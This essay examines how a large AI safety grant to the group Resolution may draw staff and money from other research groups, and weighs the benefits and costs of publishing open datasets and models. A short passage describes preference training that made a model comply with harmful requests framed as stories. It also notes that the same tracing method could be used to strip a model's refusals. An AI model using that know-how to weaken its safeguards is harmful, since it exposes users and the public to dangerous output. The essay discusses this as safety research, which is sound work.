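The reduction in fundraising may also occur among AI research groups. Resolution's first grant lets it put off its search for other donors. This could help neighbouring groups, because donors whom Resolution hasn't approached still have their money. But Andreoni notes that people rarely give unless asked, so the money may not go to any AI group.

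More basically, these studies measure only how a grant to one charity affects donations to that same charity, not how it affects donations to other charities. Nobody seems to have measured how a grant to one AI research group affects funding for others. These groups also depend on a handful of foundations that study proposals, so evidence about gala dinners is a poor guide to how their funding would respond.

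### What Resolution may take from others

When Resolution launched, its founders wrote that funders already struggle to spend their money because too few experienced researchers are available for founding teams. They said Resolution might make this worse by trying to hire the same people.

Resolution is likely to draw in people who might otherwise start their own groups. It wants a handful of research directors, each with a lot of freedom to choose the direction of a research area, hire its staff and shape its culture. Someone who could do that well could probably start a group instead. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind is looking for people to start groups, so Coefficient Giving is paying both to create new groups and to offer their potential founders another job.

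That isn't necessarily a waste, because some good researchers would hate raising money and running an office, and a directorship gives them much of a founder's freedom without those duties. The loss is larger if the person would otherwise have founded a group to do work outside Resolution's plans, such as auditing labs.

The effect of a new group's hiring depends heavily on whether the people it hires would have left their old jobs anyway, as Geoffrey Irving's move shows. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and would stay on as an adviser. AISI would therefore probably have lost its chief scientist even if Resolution had never found a funder. The colleagues who followed him may have had no such reason to leave. Irving also appealed for an experienced research director to take over his old job and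 offered to talk to anyone interested. He was helping AISI look for the sort of person his new group would soon need too.

The rest of the founding team came from AISI and Timaeus. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, so it has some chance of filling gaps from within. Timaeus was much smaller, and its head of research and three other members joined the founding team. But Resolution's agenda is based partly on Timaeus's research. If most of that research continues under the new name, the field has lost little apart from the choices Timaeus would have made by itself.

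Resolution is also hiring while many other groups are growing. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and FAR.AI and Redwood Research are expanding too. A group that can't fill a post in 2027 may have lost its candidate to any of them, so blaming Resolution for every vacancy would be unfair. Coefficient Giving's decision to fund the expansion of so many groups at once may matter more than any one of its grants.

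Beginners face a less direct loss. Resolution's founders don't currently plan to hire or train people who still need a lot of mentoring, and they accept that this may unintentionally reduce opportunities for them. Places for beginners could disappear because Resolution may hire the people who supervise them elsewhere. If it hired 20 researchers who had each supervised two people, up to 40 places could be lost, or fewer if colleagues took over the supervision. The MATS Residency offers 30 places a year. A departure can also help a mid-career researcher, who may get to lead a team sooner than expected.

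The founders have their own reason to worry about this. They expect new ideas and research directions to become more valuable if AI can do much of the routine research, and they think healthy sciences get such ideas from contact between generations. How much the loss matters depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. A beginner who misses out on training in 2026 might otherwise have led a research programme in 2032. If superintelligence comes in 2029, as some of these researchers fear, that programme would have come too late to help, and using today's experts as productively as possible looks much better.

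Money is probably not yet the scarce resource. Resolution's grant is at most about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. So in the subtraction above, the value lost elsewhere because of Resolution's grant may be small for now.

The limit on staff time can favour large groups, because a foundation can distribute $160 million with far fewer hours of work through one grant than through 80 grants of $2 million. Resolution's founders expected it to be easier to raise money as one large organisation than as several small ones, and they acknowledge that this gives large groups an advantage. A small group could therefore wait longer for an answer even when the foundation has enough money for both. Coefficient Giving's quicker decisions should reduce the wait, but it hasn't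 published waiting times for large and small applicants.

Resolution could compete much more seriously for money later. Its founders originally aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million, and then at least ten times as much if the early research went well. They wrote in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that they expected to need more computing, more people or both. The larger round would be $1 billion or more, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the whole portfolio in 2026. Without new donors, a grant of that size would leave much less for other groups.

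### Whether a large group draws people and money in

New donors may well appear. The wave of AI philanthropy that Stan described depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and Anthropic has since done so. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their own. If even a small part of this reaches AI safety research, a grant to one group needn't mean less money for another.

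But the money could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked several people who know the field how likely it was that the labs' valuations or revenues would fall by, say, 80% within two years. One reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the main donors are heavily exposed to such a fall. Another comment was that money for safety might be worth much less after the fall, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Even so, a group that had hired dozens of people expecting donations to grow would then be competing with other groups for much less money.

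Resolution didn't create any of this wealth, so the wealth isn't evidence that a large group attracts donors. The Alignment Project, the research fund that AISI's alignment team ran, is a better test. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. By the time it announced its first 60 grants, new partners had brought the total to £27 million (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The new partners included Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and OpenAI. They probably found it easier to support an established fund with expert reviewers than dozens of separate researchers.

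Some of the new partners might have paid for similar research anyway. OpenAI, for example, wanted to support work outside frontier labs and could have done so through another fund. The £12 million increase is therefore the most the Alignment Project could have added to outside alignment research through its new partners, and the true figure may have been much smaller.

The fund also attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and paid for 60. Two of the projects it featured came from fields far from most AI safety work. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study the economics of incentives and information, will apply their methods to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method designed to make a model's development easier to predict. All four had secure academic careers,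 so paying them to study alignment takes little from other independent groups.

Not every applicant was new to the field, however. LawZero, one of the winners, had been doing this kind of research before the fund existed. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 800 were new to alignment, or how many of the unsuccessful applicants went on to work on it. Still, the response suggests that the shortage is narrower than Barnes's remarks imply, and is mostly of people who can lead a team or check a lab's safety claims.

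The Alignment Project is also an imperfect comparison for a new employer. Most of its academics could take a grant without leaving their universities, so their departments lost at most some of their time. Resolution wants to hire staff, many of them in Berkeley. It may still attract newcomers to the field, because Irving's and Murfet's reputations, good pay and the company of other theorists might draw theorists who would never join a small nonprofit. Its first recruits are a weak test of this, since they came from teams that already worked on alignment. Later hiring rounds will be more informative if Resolution reports how many of its recruits had never worked on alignment.

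AISI originally said it would open applications for a second round in the summer of 2026. It has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. By then, several members of the team that ran the fund had left for Resolution. If their departure was the reason, Resolution's creation delayed or ended a programme that was bringing outsiders into the field, which would be a serious case of crowding out. But AISI hasn't given a reason, and a change in its budget or priorities could explain the decision just as well.

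## What groups and funders do to avoid crowding out others

Some measures against crowding out bring new people or money into the field, while others only move existing people and money around. For example, Resolution adds a researcher to the field if it persuades a physicist to take up alignment research, but passing $1 million to a neighbouring group leaves the field's total funding unchanged. Moving people or money can still help, such as when a grant saves a good project at a small group, but it can't fix a shortage of either.

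Resolution's founders raised the problem themselves and suggested several remedies, but its hiring has outpaced most of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, which carried a job advertisement for Resolution, reported that the group was approaching 30 staff after its first couple of months.

| Measure | Resolution's stated plan | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | First a possibility, then a "small regranting budget" within the grant's $108m base | Money secured, amount unpublished; no regrants announced, as far as is known |
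| Training beginners | No hiring of people who need a lot of mentoring | One team plans to take interns and junior researchers later |
| Sharing tools | Share its software for automated research where possible | Unclear |
| Sibling groups | Formal relationships with other alignment organisations | Merger with Timaeus; other ties unclear |
| Recommending smaller groups | Argue for them with funders, at least until it starts regranting | Hard for outsiders to check |

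### New problems and new people

A group that picks a problem nobody else works on avoids duplicating research. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* encourages this by inviting founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". But two groups that both need an engineer who can train large models still compete for that engineer, however different their research is. Choosing a new problem reduces competition for staff only if the work requires people whom other groups don't want to hire. STABL's interest in drug trials, for example, might lead it to hire health economists.

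Resolution's founders argued that no large organisation specialised in alignment theory, though they said two other theory groups, ARC and Simplex, were growing too. The gap they saw was therefore mainly in the size of theory groups, and all three groups probably want many of the same theorists.

Recruiting from outside the field adds people to it, but groups are tempted to hire insiders because they can start work at once. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names five members, all already active in alignment research. They will try to build a theory of how minds work, in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit. Hiring them didn't enlarge the field, although Resolution's computing resources and colleagues may make them more productive.

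The team plans to add more experienced researchers before it takes any beginners. That order is a little odd, because Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and research that takes many years to become useful has more to gain from beginners than most research does.

Outsiders also take time to become useful. An economist might need a year to learn which alignment problems are open and which ones others have already tried to solve. Resolution can wait that long, but Sampura hardly can, because it has 18 months of funding.

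### Training and its results

Training is the most direct way to increase the number of researchers. Courses such as ARENA and fellowships such as MATS provide it, as do Apart's weekend research competitions, called sprints, which anyone can enter. Apart takes some promising people into a longer fellowship. ARENA puts its whole curriculum online, so applicants who don't get a place can work through it on their own.

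Apart Research reports on its *About* page that it has had more than 8,700 participants in over 50 sprints, 1,700 projects, 100 fellows and 60 publications, or about one fellow for every 87 sprint participants. The page doesn't give the number who went on to work in AI safety, which would be a better measure of whether Apart had enlarged the field. The outside guide by cleverhack doesn't give the number of MATS fellows who take jobs at labs. It describes ARENA as preparation for research programmes, so some ARENA graduates probably need a second course before they find a job.

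Several programmes can easily count the same success. A physicist might enter an Apart sprint, attend ARENA, become a MATS fellow and then join FAR.AI. Apart, ARENA and MATS could each truthfully list the physicist as a successful alumnus, but the field would have gained only one researcher.

The cost of each extra researcher also depends on what participants would otherwise have done. Suppose a programme spends $1 million training 30 people, and 15 of them find work in AI safety. Six of those 15 would have found such work anyway, and five of the other nine join labs. Independent groups gain four people, at $250,000 each. That is still about half the highest yearly salary METR was offering, but the comparison makes the programme look like better value than it is, because METR wanted experienced people and these four are beginners.

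Funders pay for much of this training. Open Philanthropy gave ARENA £845,790 in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Some grants cover both training and research. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group in which Atticus Geiger studies the inner workings of AI models. The money was for his research, free course materials and a mentorship programme. Funding both together seems a good way to protect places for beginners, because it gives an experienced researcher money and a reason to keep teaching.

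Training takes a long time to relieve a shortage of leaders. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates the funder's first support for institutions and talent pipelines to 2015, and experienced people are still scarce. The field has grown a lot since then, so the continuing shortage doesn't show that the training failed. But it suggests that a grant to train beginners in 2026 won't replace the senior people Resolution hires that year.

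### Regranting

Resolution intends to spend its regranting budget on good alignment research elsewhere and on shared infrastructure that it relies on. Coefficient Giving could have given the same money to the same recipients directly, so the regranting doesn't increase the field's total funding. But Resolution may choose better, because its theorists can probably recognise a promising idea in their own subject faster than a foundation's busy staff can.

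Even a small budget could matter. Setting aside 5% of the base grant would give Resolution $5.4 million to give away. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, reports a total budget of $5.2 million for the AI safety regranting it has run every year since 2023.

Manifund gives budgets, often starting at about $100,000, to individuals called regrantors, who choose the recipients. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Four regrantors had provided Timaeus's initial funding, $143,000, in August 2023. Manifund calculates that if this funding had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million after Timaeus's merger with Resolution and the $160 million grant. The figure is weak evidence because it measures success at raising money rather than doing research, and because Manifund picked its best result in hindsight while asking donors for more money.

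A much smaller grant was easier to justify. In October 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker granted Rob Long $7,200 to spend five weeks studying AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, a research group that has since raised more than $2 million. Long might have founded it without the grant, but even a small chance of keeping a good researcher in the field would have justified spending $7,200.

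Regranting by a research group can make small groups dependent on a larger rival, a problem that Manifund's programme mostly avoids. As a regranter, Resolution would read the small groups' unpublished plans. It could also refuse to renew a grant after a disagreement, or hire a researcher whose proposal it liked.

This matters more when Resolution provides a larger share of a group's income. A group can afford to lose 10% of its income, but not 80%. Coefficient Giving could keep groups from depending so heavily on Resolution by funding them directly. Resolution could also pay the whole grant at the start, or let an outside panel choose the recipients. A panel would choose more fairly, but with less of the inside knowledge that made regranting attractive.

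### Shared tools and sibling groups

Sharing software helps other groups without taking anything from anyone. If ten groups need the same tool, which takes an engineer six months to build, and one group builds and shares it, the other nine save a total of four and a half years of engineering time. Neuronpedia, which received its first funding of $2,500 through Manifund, now makes free tools for studying the inner workings of AI models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use them.

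Resolution hopes to share its tools for automating research with sibling organisations, but its founders don't know how to reconcile this with the security that labs may demand before sharing their best models. The groups with the weakest security might get an older version of the tools or nothing, and these are likely to be small groups, which have the most to gain from software they can't afford to build.

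Sibling groups could also divide up the work. When Resolution launched, its founders were talking to several organisations, some not yet announced, that focus on training alignment theorists. These organisations could train beginners while Resolution employs experienced researchers. This would increase the supply of theorists, as long as Resolution didn't hire away their teachers.

Loose ties between groups may not be enough. Resolution's founders argued for putting many research areas in one organisation because separate groups might exchange ideas only every six months, too rarely if superintelligence is a few years away. The merger with Timaeus probably made collaboration easier, but it also left one fewer independent group, so it is an odd model for helping small groups survive.

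Recommending a smaller group to a funder costs less than any of these measures. It adds no new money, but it may direct existing money to a project the funder would otherwise have missed. Resolution may find it hard to be generous to a group that wants to hire the same theorist, and outsiders can't tell whether it is being generous because these conversations are private.

### The Alignment Project and other small awards

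The UK's £27 million Alignment Project made 60 grants averaging about £450,000 each. Resolution may receive more than four times as much as all 60 combined.

UK AISI's *How to apply* describes how the fund chose projects in two stages. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical usefulness and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a "research sponsor". A panel that did not include the applicant's sponsor assessed the final version, and each funder could also score it by its own criteria.

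Keeping sponsors off the panel was sensible, since anyone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win. The first stage looks weaker, because the published timetable allowed one week for it and it eliminated about seven in eight applicants. About six in ten of the shortlisted proposals then won funding.

None of the five criteria covered whether a project would go ahead without the grant, or whether it would take experienced staff from another group. UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, does address the first point by inviting research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". DSIT (2025), the government department that announced the fund, also promised at the launch to give priority to such work. This is the right test for a fund that wants to enlarge the field, but it is hard to enforce because every applicant has a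 reason to say it needs the money. The test might have counted against LawZero, which already had millions of dollars for the research that the Alignment Project supported.

Payment terms also favour established institutions. UK AISI planned to pay monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on their progress, and to consider advance payment only in exceptional cases. A university can easily cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives, but a new group with no savings may not be able to, so making many small awards doesn't necessarily help small groups.

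Companies can also support research with computing credits. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits per grant for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. The credits give researchers more computing without taking staff from other groups. But they can't be used for salaries, so they mainly help researchers who are already paid.

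### When a group loses its staff

A funder can also help the groups that lose people. Suppose a nonprofit has six researchers who cost $300,000 a year each, and its head of research leaves. The funder offers $200,000 for a recruitment search and a temporary part-time leader. The five remaining researchers cost $750,000 over six months, so the grant would be worthwhile if it prevented the loss of more than about a quarter of their output in that time. The grant would enlarge the field only if the permanent replacement came from outside the field, but it could keep the nonprofit from closing.

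Coefficient Giving is well placed to make such grants because it can see in advance that a group it funds will probably use the money to hire from others. The recruiting group can also help by letting a new employee spend a day a week at the old job for a few months. Geoffrey Irving's continuing role as an adviser to AISI is a modest version of this.

It would be a bad idea for groups to go further and promise not to recruit from one another, and Resolution has announced no such agreement. An agreement like this would bring nobody into the field and would deny researchers better pay or more suitable work, perhaps without their knowledge. It may also be illegal. American competition law generally forbids employers to agree not to hire each other's staff, though courts are more lenient if the restriction is a necessary part of a genuine joint project. Nonprofits aren't exempt. In 2019 Duke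 University agreed to pay $54.5 million to settle a lawsuit over an alleged agreement with the University of North Carolina not to hire each other's medical faculty.

A group of five might not survive losing two people at once, which is a reasonable argument for such a promise. But measures such as a later starting date or a gradual move can protect the group and still leave the choice to the employee. A large group could also decide not to approach anyone at a very small group about a job, while still considering everyone who applies. It would have to decide this alone, because a mutual promise would bring back the legal problem.

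### The danger of a closed circle

Regranting, sibling ties and recommendations all rely on people who know one another, and some of those people work at labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, helped choose Timaeus and Apollo for early grants through Manifund. Apollo later tested Anthropic's models. There is no sign that the grant influenced the tests, but a group that Hubinger disliked might not have had the same start.

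Ties with AI labs could become closer. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been lab employees, and it now wants these regrantors to pay for part of the budgets they hand out. METR couldn't accept that money because it refuses donations directed by employees of frontier labs.

Relying on the same evaluators creates a similar risk. Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, lets several funders split the cost of a grant and share evaluators. A small group can then reach several funders at once, but if they all follow one evaluator who misunderstands the group's work, they may all turn it down. The platform reduces this risk by leaving each funder in control of its own money.

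Manifund argues that part-time regrantors help find more potential grantees, because any one grantmaker's view is limited by contacts, location and expertise. This is convincing when the regrantors are varied, but less so when most of them work at the same few labs. An open call is a better safeguard because applicants don't need an introduction. The Alignment Project's call reached economists and physicists whom a regrantor in Berkeley might never have met.

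New funders would help more than any of these arrangements because they would add money as well as judgement. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued for bringing in more of them. But they will bring in a wider range of judgement only if some of them find their own advisers. Joel Becker, who gave Rob Long that first $7,200, has since joined METR.

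## What is gained and lost by open datasets and results

Publishing a dataset, like sharing software, takes nothing away from other groups, and a donor gets more from a grant if many researchers use the results. But publishing is permanent, because a group can't retrieve a file that strangers have copied.

### Degrees of openness

People use "open" to mean different things. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weights models from open-source ones. Weights are the parameters that training adjusts, and anyone can download and run a model whose weights are open. The makers of an open-source model also release the data and code that produced it, so others can study or repeat the training. DeepSeek's models have open weights only, while EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's Olmo are open source. Nvidia's Nemotron models are in between, because Nvidia releases much of their training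 data but not all of it.

In his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), Lambert recommends Irene Solaiman's argument that openness is a gradient, which also depends on the licence and the cost of running the model. For example, a company that sells access to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. The cost of running a model can matter more than the licence, since a model with 535 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, and most people who are allowed to download one can't run it.

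A research group has more to open than its models:

| What a group publishes | What outsiders can do with it | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Follow the reasoning and look for flaws | Repeat work whose details the paper omits |
| Negative results | Avoid an approach that has failed | Tell whether the idea or its execution was at fault, unless they also have the code |
| Code | Find bugs and try the method on their own data | Recreate the same model without its training data |
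| Training data | Find errors, leaked test questions and the causes of bad behaviour | Retrain a large model without a lot of computing |
| Model weights | Run the model, modify it and study its inner workings | Find out which training examples made it behave as it does |
| The full record of a project | See failed attempts, the reasons for decisions and predictions made in advance | Repeat all of it cheaply |

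Negative results are probably the most neglected kind of open result. If ten groups would each spend three months on the same bad idea, the first to report its failure saves the other nine a total of 27 months. But writing up a failure takes time and earns little credit, and a group that needs to renew its grant may prefer to describe its successes. Base Labs, a research lab formed by the AI company Baseten, has tried to remove that temptation. In *A note from the lab*, its founders promise to "publish without exception", including negative results.

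Open training data lets outsiders trace a model's faults to their source. Ai2 describes how Goodfire did this with Olmo 3 in 2026. Developers often finish a model with preference training, which uses pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. This training improved Olmo 3's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire's researchers traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. They could then alter the data and test whether this reduced the fault without undoing the improvements.

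Goodfire also found changes that nobody had thought to test for. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but the same method might find a harmful one. With the weights alone, Goodfire could have measured Olmo's greater willingness to comply, but it couldn't have identified the training examples that caused it. Ai2 has an interest in promoting this story, but it is still an example of safety research that depended on open data.

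### Marin and Snowball

Few projects have made as much of their work open as Marin, which has been developing language models in public since 2024. It joined the nonprofit Open Athena in 2025 and grew from one full-time employee to ten within about a year (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). On 29 October 2026 it released Snowball, a model trained on ten trillion tokens. Snowball is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. About two billion of its 67 billion parameters are active at a time, so it takes relatively little compute to run.

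Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that everything needed to reproduce Snowball is public on Discord and the code-sharing site GitHub. Marin's staff made more than 100 post-trained versions of the model and recorded the data, code, experiments and design decisions behind each one. The released version descends from a family of 14 models connected by 15 training or merging steps. Most of the 14 got worse on at least some tests. An ordinary paper might describe only the final path, leaving other groups to rediscover many of the dead ends.

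Snowball is a good model, but Feuer estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weights models of similar size. He puts it level with gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, almost fifteen months before Snowball. On Marin's collection of tests, Snowball's average rank among its peers was 8.13 and gpt-oss's was 8.93, where lower is better. Marin's statistical standard treats differences below 4.14 as unreliable, so the two are best described as equals. Snowball came first in a comparison that adjusts for the computing each model used in training, but its lead over the next model was also too small to be reliable.

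A gap of a year hardly matters for some research. Somebody studying how a training example changes a model's behaviour can learn more from Snowball than from a newer model whose data is secret. But finding out whether the latest models can break into computers requires studying those models. Feuer compares Snowball only with models of about its size, so Snowball is further behind the largest ones.

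Marin also benefits from other people's openness. For its latest large training run, it started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from a handful of open-source labs, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). Marin would have much less to work with if those labs stopped publishing. Its staff then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to work out how often the model should see each kind of text, and published the results. Other groups can now use those results without paying for the experiments.

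The same large run also tests a stricter kind of openness, in which researchers publish a prediction before they know the result. The run will produce a model with 535 billion parameters, using computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) includes a prediction of the model's score on a standard benchmark at the end of pretraining, which was due on 1 December. An earlier Marin model with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of such a prediction. Publishing the prediction in advance prevents researchers from choosing a flattering measure afterwards, and outsiders can watch the run live to see whether anyone changes the plan.

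Openness has also brought Marin some help from people it didn't hire. Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from people outside Open Athena and Stanford University. Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, made it a better agent for command-line work, and Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany trained it to correct its mistakes. A group that gets help this way draws little talent away from other employers. But Marin took about two years to attract contributions on this scale, so a group with 18 months of funding probably shouldn't count on them.

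### Why public post-training data is scarce

Feuer writes that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is publicly available. Other new labs buy private datasets from brokers, which an open project can't do if it wants to publish everything it uses.

*There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) explains the shortage of shared post-training data by comparing post-training with pretraining. Pretraining uses documents, and people had already written an enormous number of them for other reasons. Wikipedia's editors, programmers who shared their code and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives much of the web, supplied most of what early language models needed. Post-training uses tasks, which people do all the time but rarely record in a form that a machine can repeat.

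A reinforcement learning task needs a world in which the model acts, a goal, tools and a grader that judges the result. The world also has to return to exactly the same state for every attempt. Software comes closest to meeting these conditions because programmers already keep old versions of their code, write down the problems they want to fix and run automatic tests. This is a large part of why AI agents became good at programming first.

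Even in software, most records are useless. Hall describes how researchers built SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks. They collected just over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, addressed a recorded problem and changed a test. About 80% of those no longer ran properly, often because nobody could rebuild the software as it had been, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI then paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for faults such as vague instructions or unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were broken too. If the tasks that OpenAI didn't review were of similar quality, only about one code change in 160 would have produced a sound task.

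Hall therefore compares the work to manufacturing. Making a task often requires a researcher to supply information that nobody recorded, whereas cleaning up web pages means sorting through information that already exists. The yield would probably be worse outside software, for instance in law or medicine. This is a good argument for donations, because groups that make the same tasks privately each pay for the same expensive work.

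Trillium Labs also hopes to keep post-training recipes public. A recipe sets out the stages of training, the data for each stage and the settings. In 2022 a typical recipe had three stages. By 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one, and Lambert thinks recipes changed more in the last year than in the three years before. A published recipe can therefore soon be out of date, and Trillium may do better to work on questions that will outlast any one recipe. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) lists several that Lambert thinks the research literature has badly neglected, such as how to make open training tasks on a large scale, how a model's personality affects its safety and how to predict the results of a large training run from small ones.

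A public recipe isn't much use to people who can't afford the computing to follow it. Lambert cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Each attempt at a task can also take a long time, with a median of 93 minutes for software engineering tasks at Microsoft AI. A small group might still test single stages of a recipe on small models, which is probably where an open recipe helps most.

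### Evidence from mice and genes

It is hard to show that openness causes more research, because researchers tend to publish their most useful material, which others would have used heavily anyway. Two studies in biology avoid this problem by examining materials whose openness changed for reasons unrelated to their quality.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) looks at research on genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for making such mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and put strict conditions on academics who wanted to use them. According to the American Economic Association, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999 that loosened these conditions. Academics could then use the mice under a simple free licence, DuPont gave up its claims on their later discoveries, and a nonprofit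 laboratory supplied the animals. Mouse researchers hadn't expected the agreements, so they couldn't have planned around them.

Murray and her colleagues studied more than 2,000 articles that each introduced a particular mouse. The agreements affected about 10% of the mice. The economists compared the change in citations to the articles about these mice with the change for mice made by other methods. Suppose yearly citations rose from 10 to 15 for an affected mouse and from 10 to 12 for an unaffected one. They would estimate that citations for the affected mouse would have risen by two anyway and that the agreement added the other three.

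Citations rose significantly after the agreements, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had never cited that mouse before. The new work also appeared in a wider range of journals and covered topics that nobody had studied with those mice. The type of research that increased differed between the two techniques, which makes the result more convincing. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain at all, and opening them mainly increased basic research. Academics could already get Onco mice but needed further licences for practical applications, and opening those mainly increased applied research.

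In the published version of the study, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016) found that scientists did not make fewer new mice under openness. A reduction might be expected because scientists can't control how others use the mice they make.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, studied human genes. The public Human Genome Project posted its results online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, published an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001, but charged large fees for its data and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. These restrictions covered 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and all had ended by 2003.

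By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Doctors could order a diagnostic test based on about 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Some of the difference might have arisen because Celera's genes were less interesting to begin with, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased when its restriction ended, and whether genes that stayed restricted for longer did worse than other Celera genes. She concluded that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. This is similar to the result she reports from an earlier version of the mouse study, which found that opening access to the mice raised citations by 20 to 40%.

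Both studies are about materials rather than papers. Scientists had already published articles about the mice, and anyone could look at Celera's sequence on its website. So an AI group that publishes papers but keeps its datasets private probably loses much of the benefit of openness. Even a short delay in sharing may have lasting effects. Williams found that the effects of a restriction that lasted at most two years were still visible six years after it ended.

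The evidence applies imperfectly to AI. A biologist with a free mouse could start work in an ordinary laboratory, but a free dataset is less useful to somebody who can't afford the computing. Citations and publications measure the amount of research but are a poor measure of its quality. Neither study covered research that might help somebody do harm. Williams also points out that Celera's entry may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, and that the firm might never have started if it had expected no profit. The prospect of profit matters less for donor-funded groups, which get their money before they publish.

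### What openness costs

Labs can use open data without paying for it. For alignment research this is usually the aim, since a safety method helps only if somebody applies it to powerful models. Free use by labs is harder to defend when a donor has paid for tasks that make agents more capable. A lab can add the open tasks to its private ones, while the groups that released them get nothing back. A group could forbid this in a licence, but it would struggle to enforce it because it can't see what the lab trains on. Small groups gain proportionally more from open tasks than labs do. A set of 5,000 tasks adds 5% to a lab's collection of 100,000, but it gives a group that had 1,000 tasks six times as many.

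Publishing can also spoil a benchmark, which is a set of test questions with known answers, because answers on the web can end up in training data. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a 500-question test but has memorised 100 of the answers. It gets those 100 questions right and 60% of the other 400, for a score of 68%. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI looked for this effect by writing new questions to match a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new questions, although the best models of the time hardly dropped.

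Held's team tried to keep test answers out of Marin's training data by searching for sequences of 13 words that also appeared in benchmarks. The team removed every document with a match, a total of 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the original collection. Exact matching misses reworded or translated questions, but outsiders can search Marin's data for anything its staff missed, which they can't do with a closed model.

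Dual-use results are a more serious problem, because they can serve safety but can also increase dangerous or commercially valuable abilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as alignment research and then helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Someone who wanted a model that never refused could use Goodfire's tracing method to find the training examples that increase compliance, then add more like them. There are easier ways to remove refusals from an open-weights model, so sharing the method probably added little risk, but a group can't assume the same of every safety result.

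Once a dataset is public, its publisher can delete only its own copy, which is a problem if the data includes personal or copyrighted material. EleutherAI's Pythia is among the best-documented models, but the public dataset used to train it, the Pile, later drew a takedown request, as a participant in the forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* pointed out. In December 2023, the German nonprofit LAION withdrew a list of links to more than five billion images after Stanford researchers found that some led to images of child abuse. LAION released a cleaned version the following August, but many people had already downloaded the old one.

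Deleting material also makes research harder to reproduce. If a group removes 1,000 records because someone objects, nobody can exactly repeat an experiment that used them unless the group keeps the old version available, in which case it hasn't really removed them. Participants in the same discussion complained that developers of even well-documented models sometimes link to datasets without saying which version they used.

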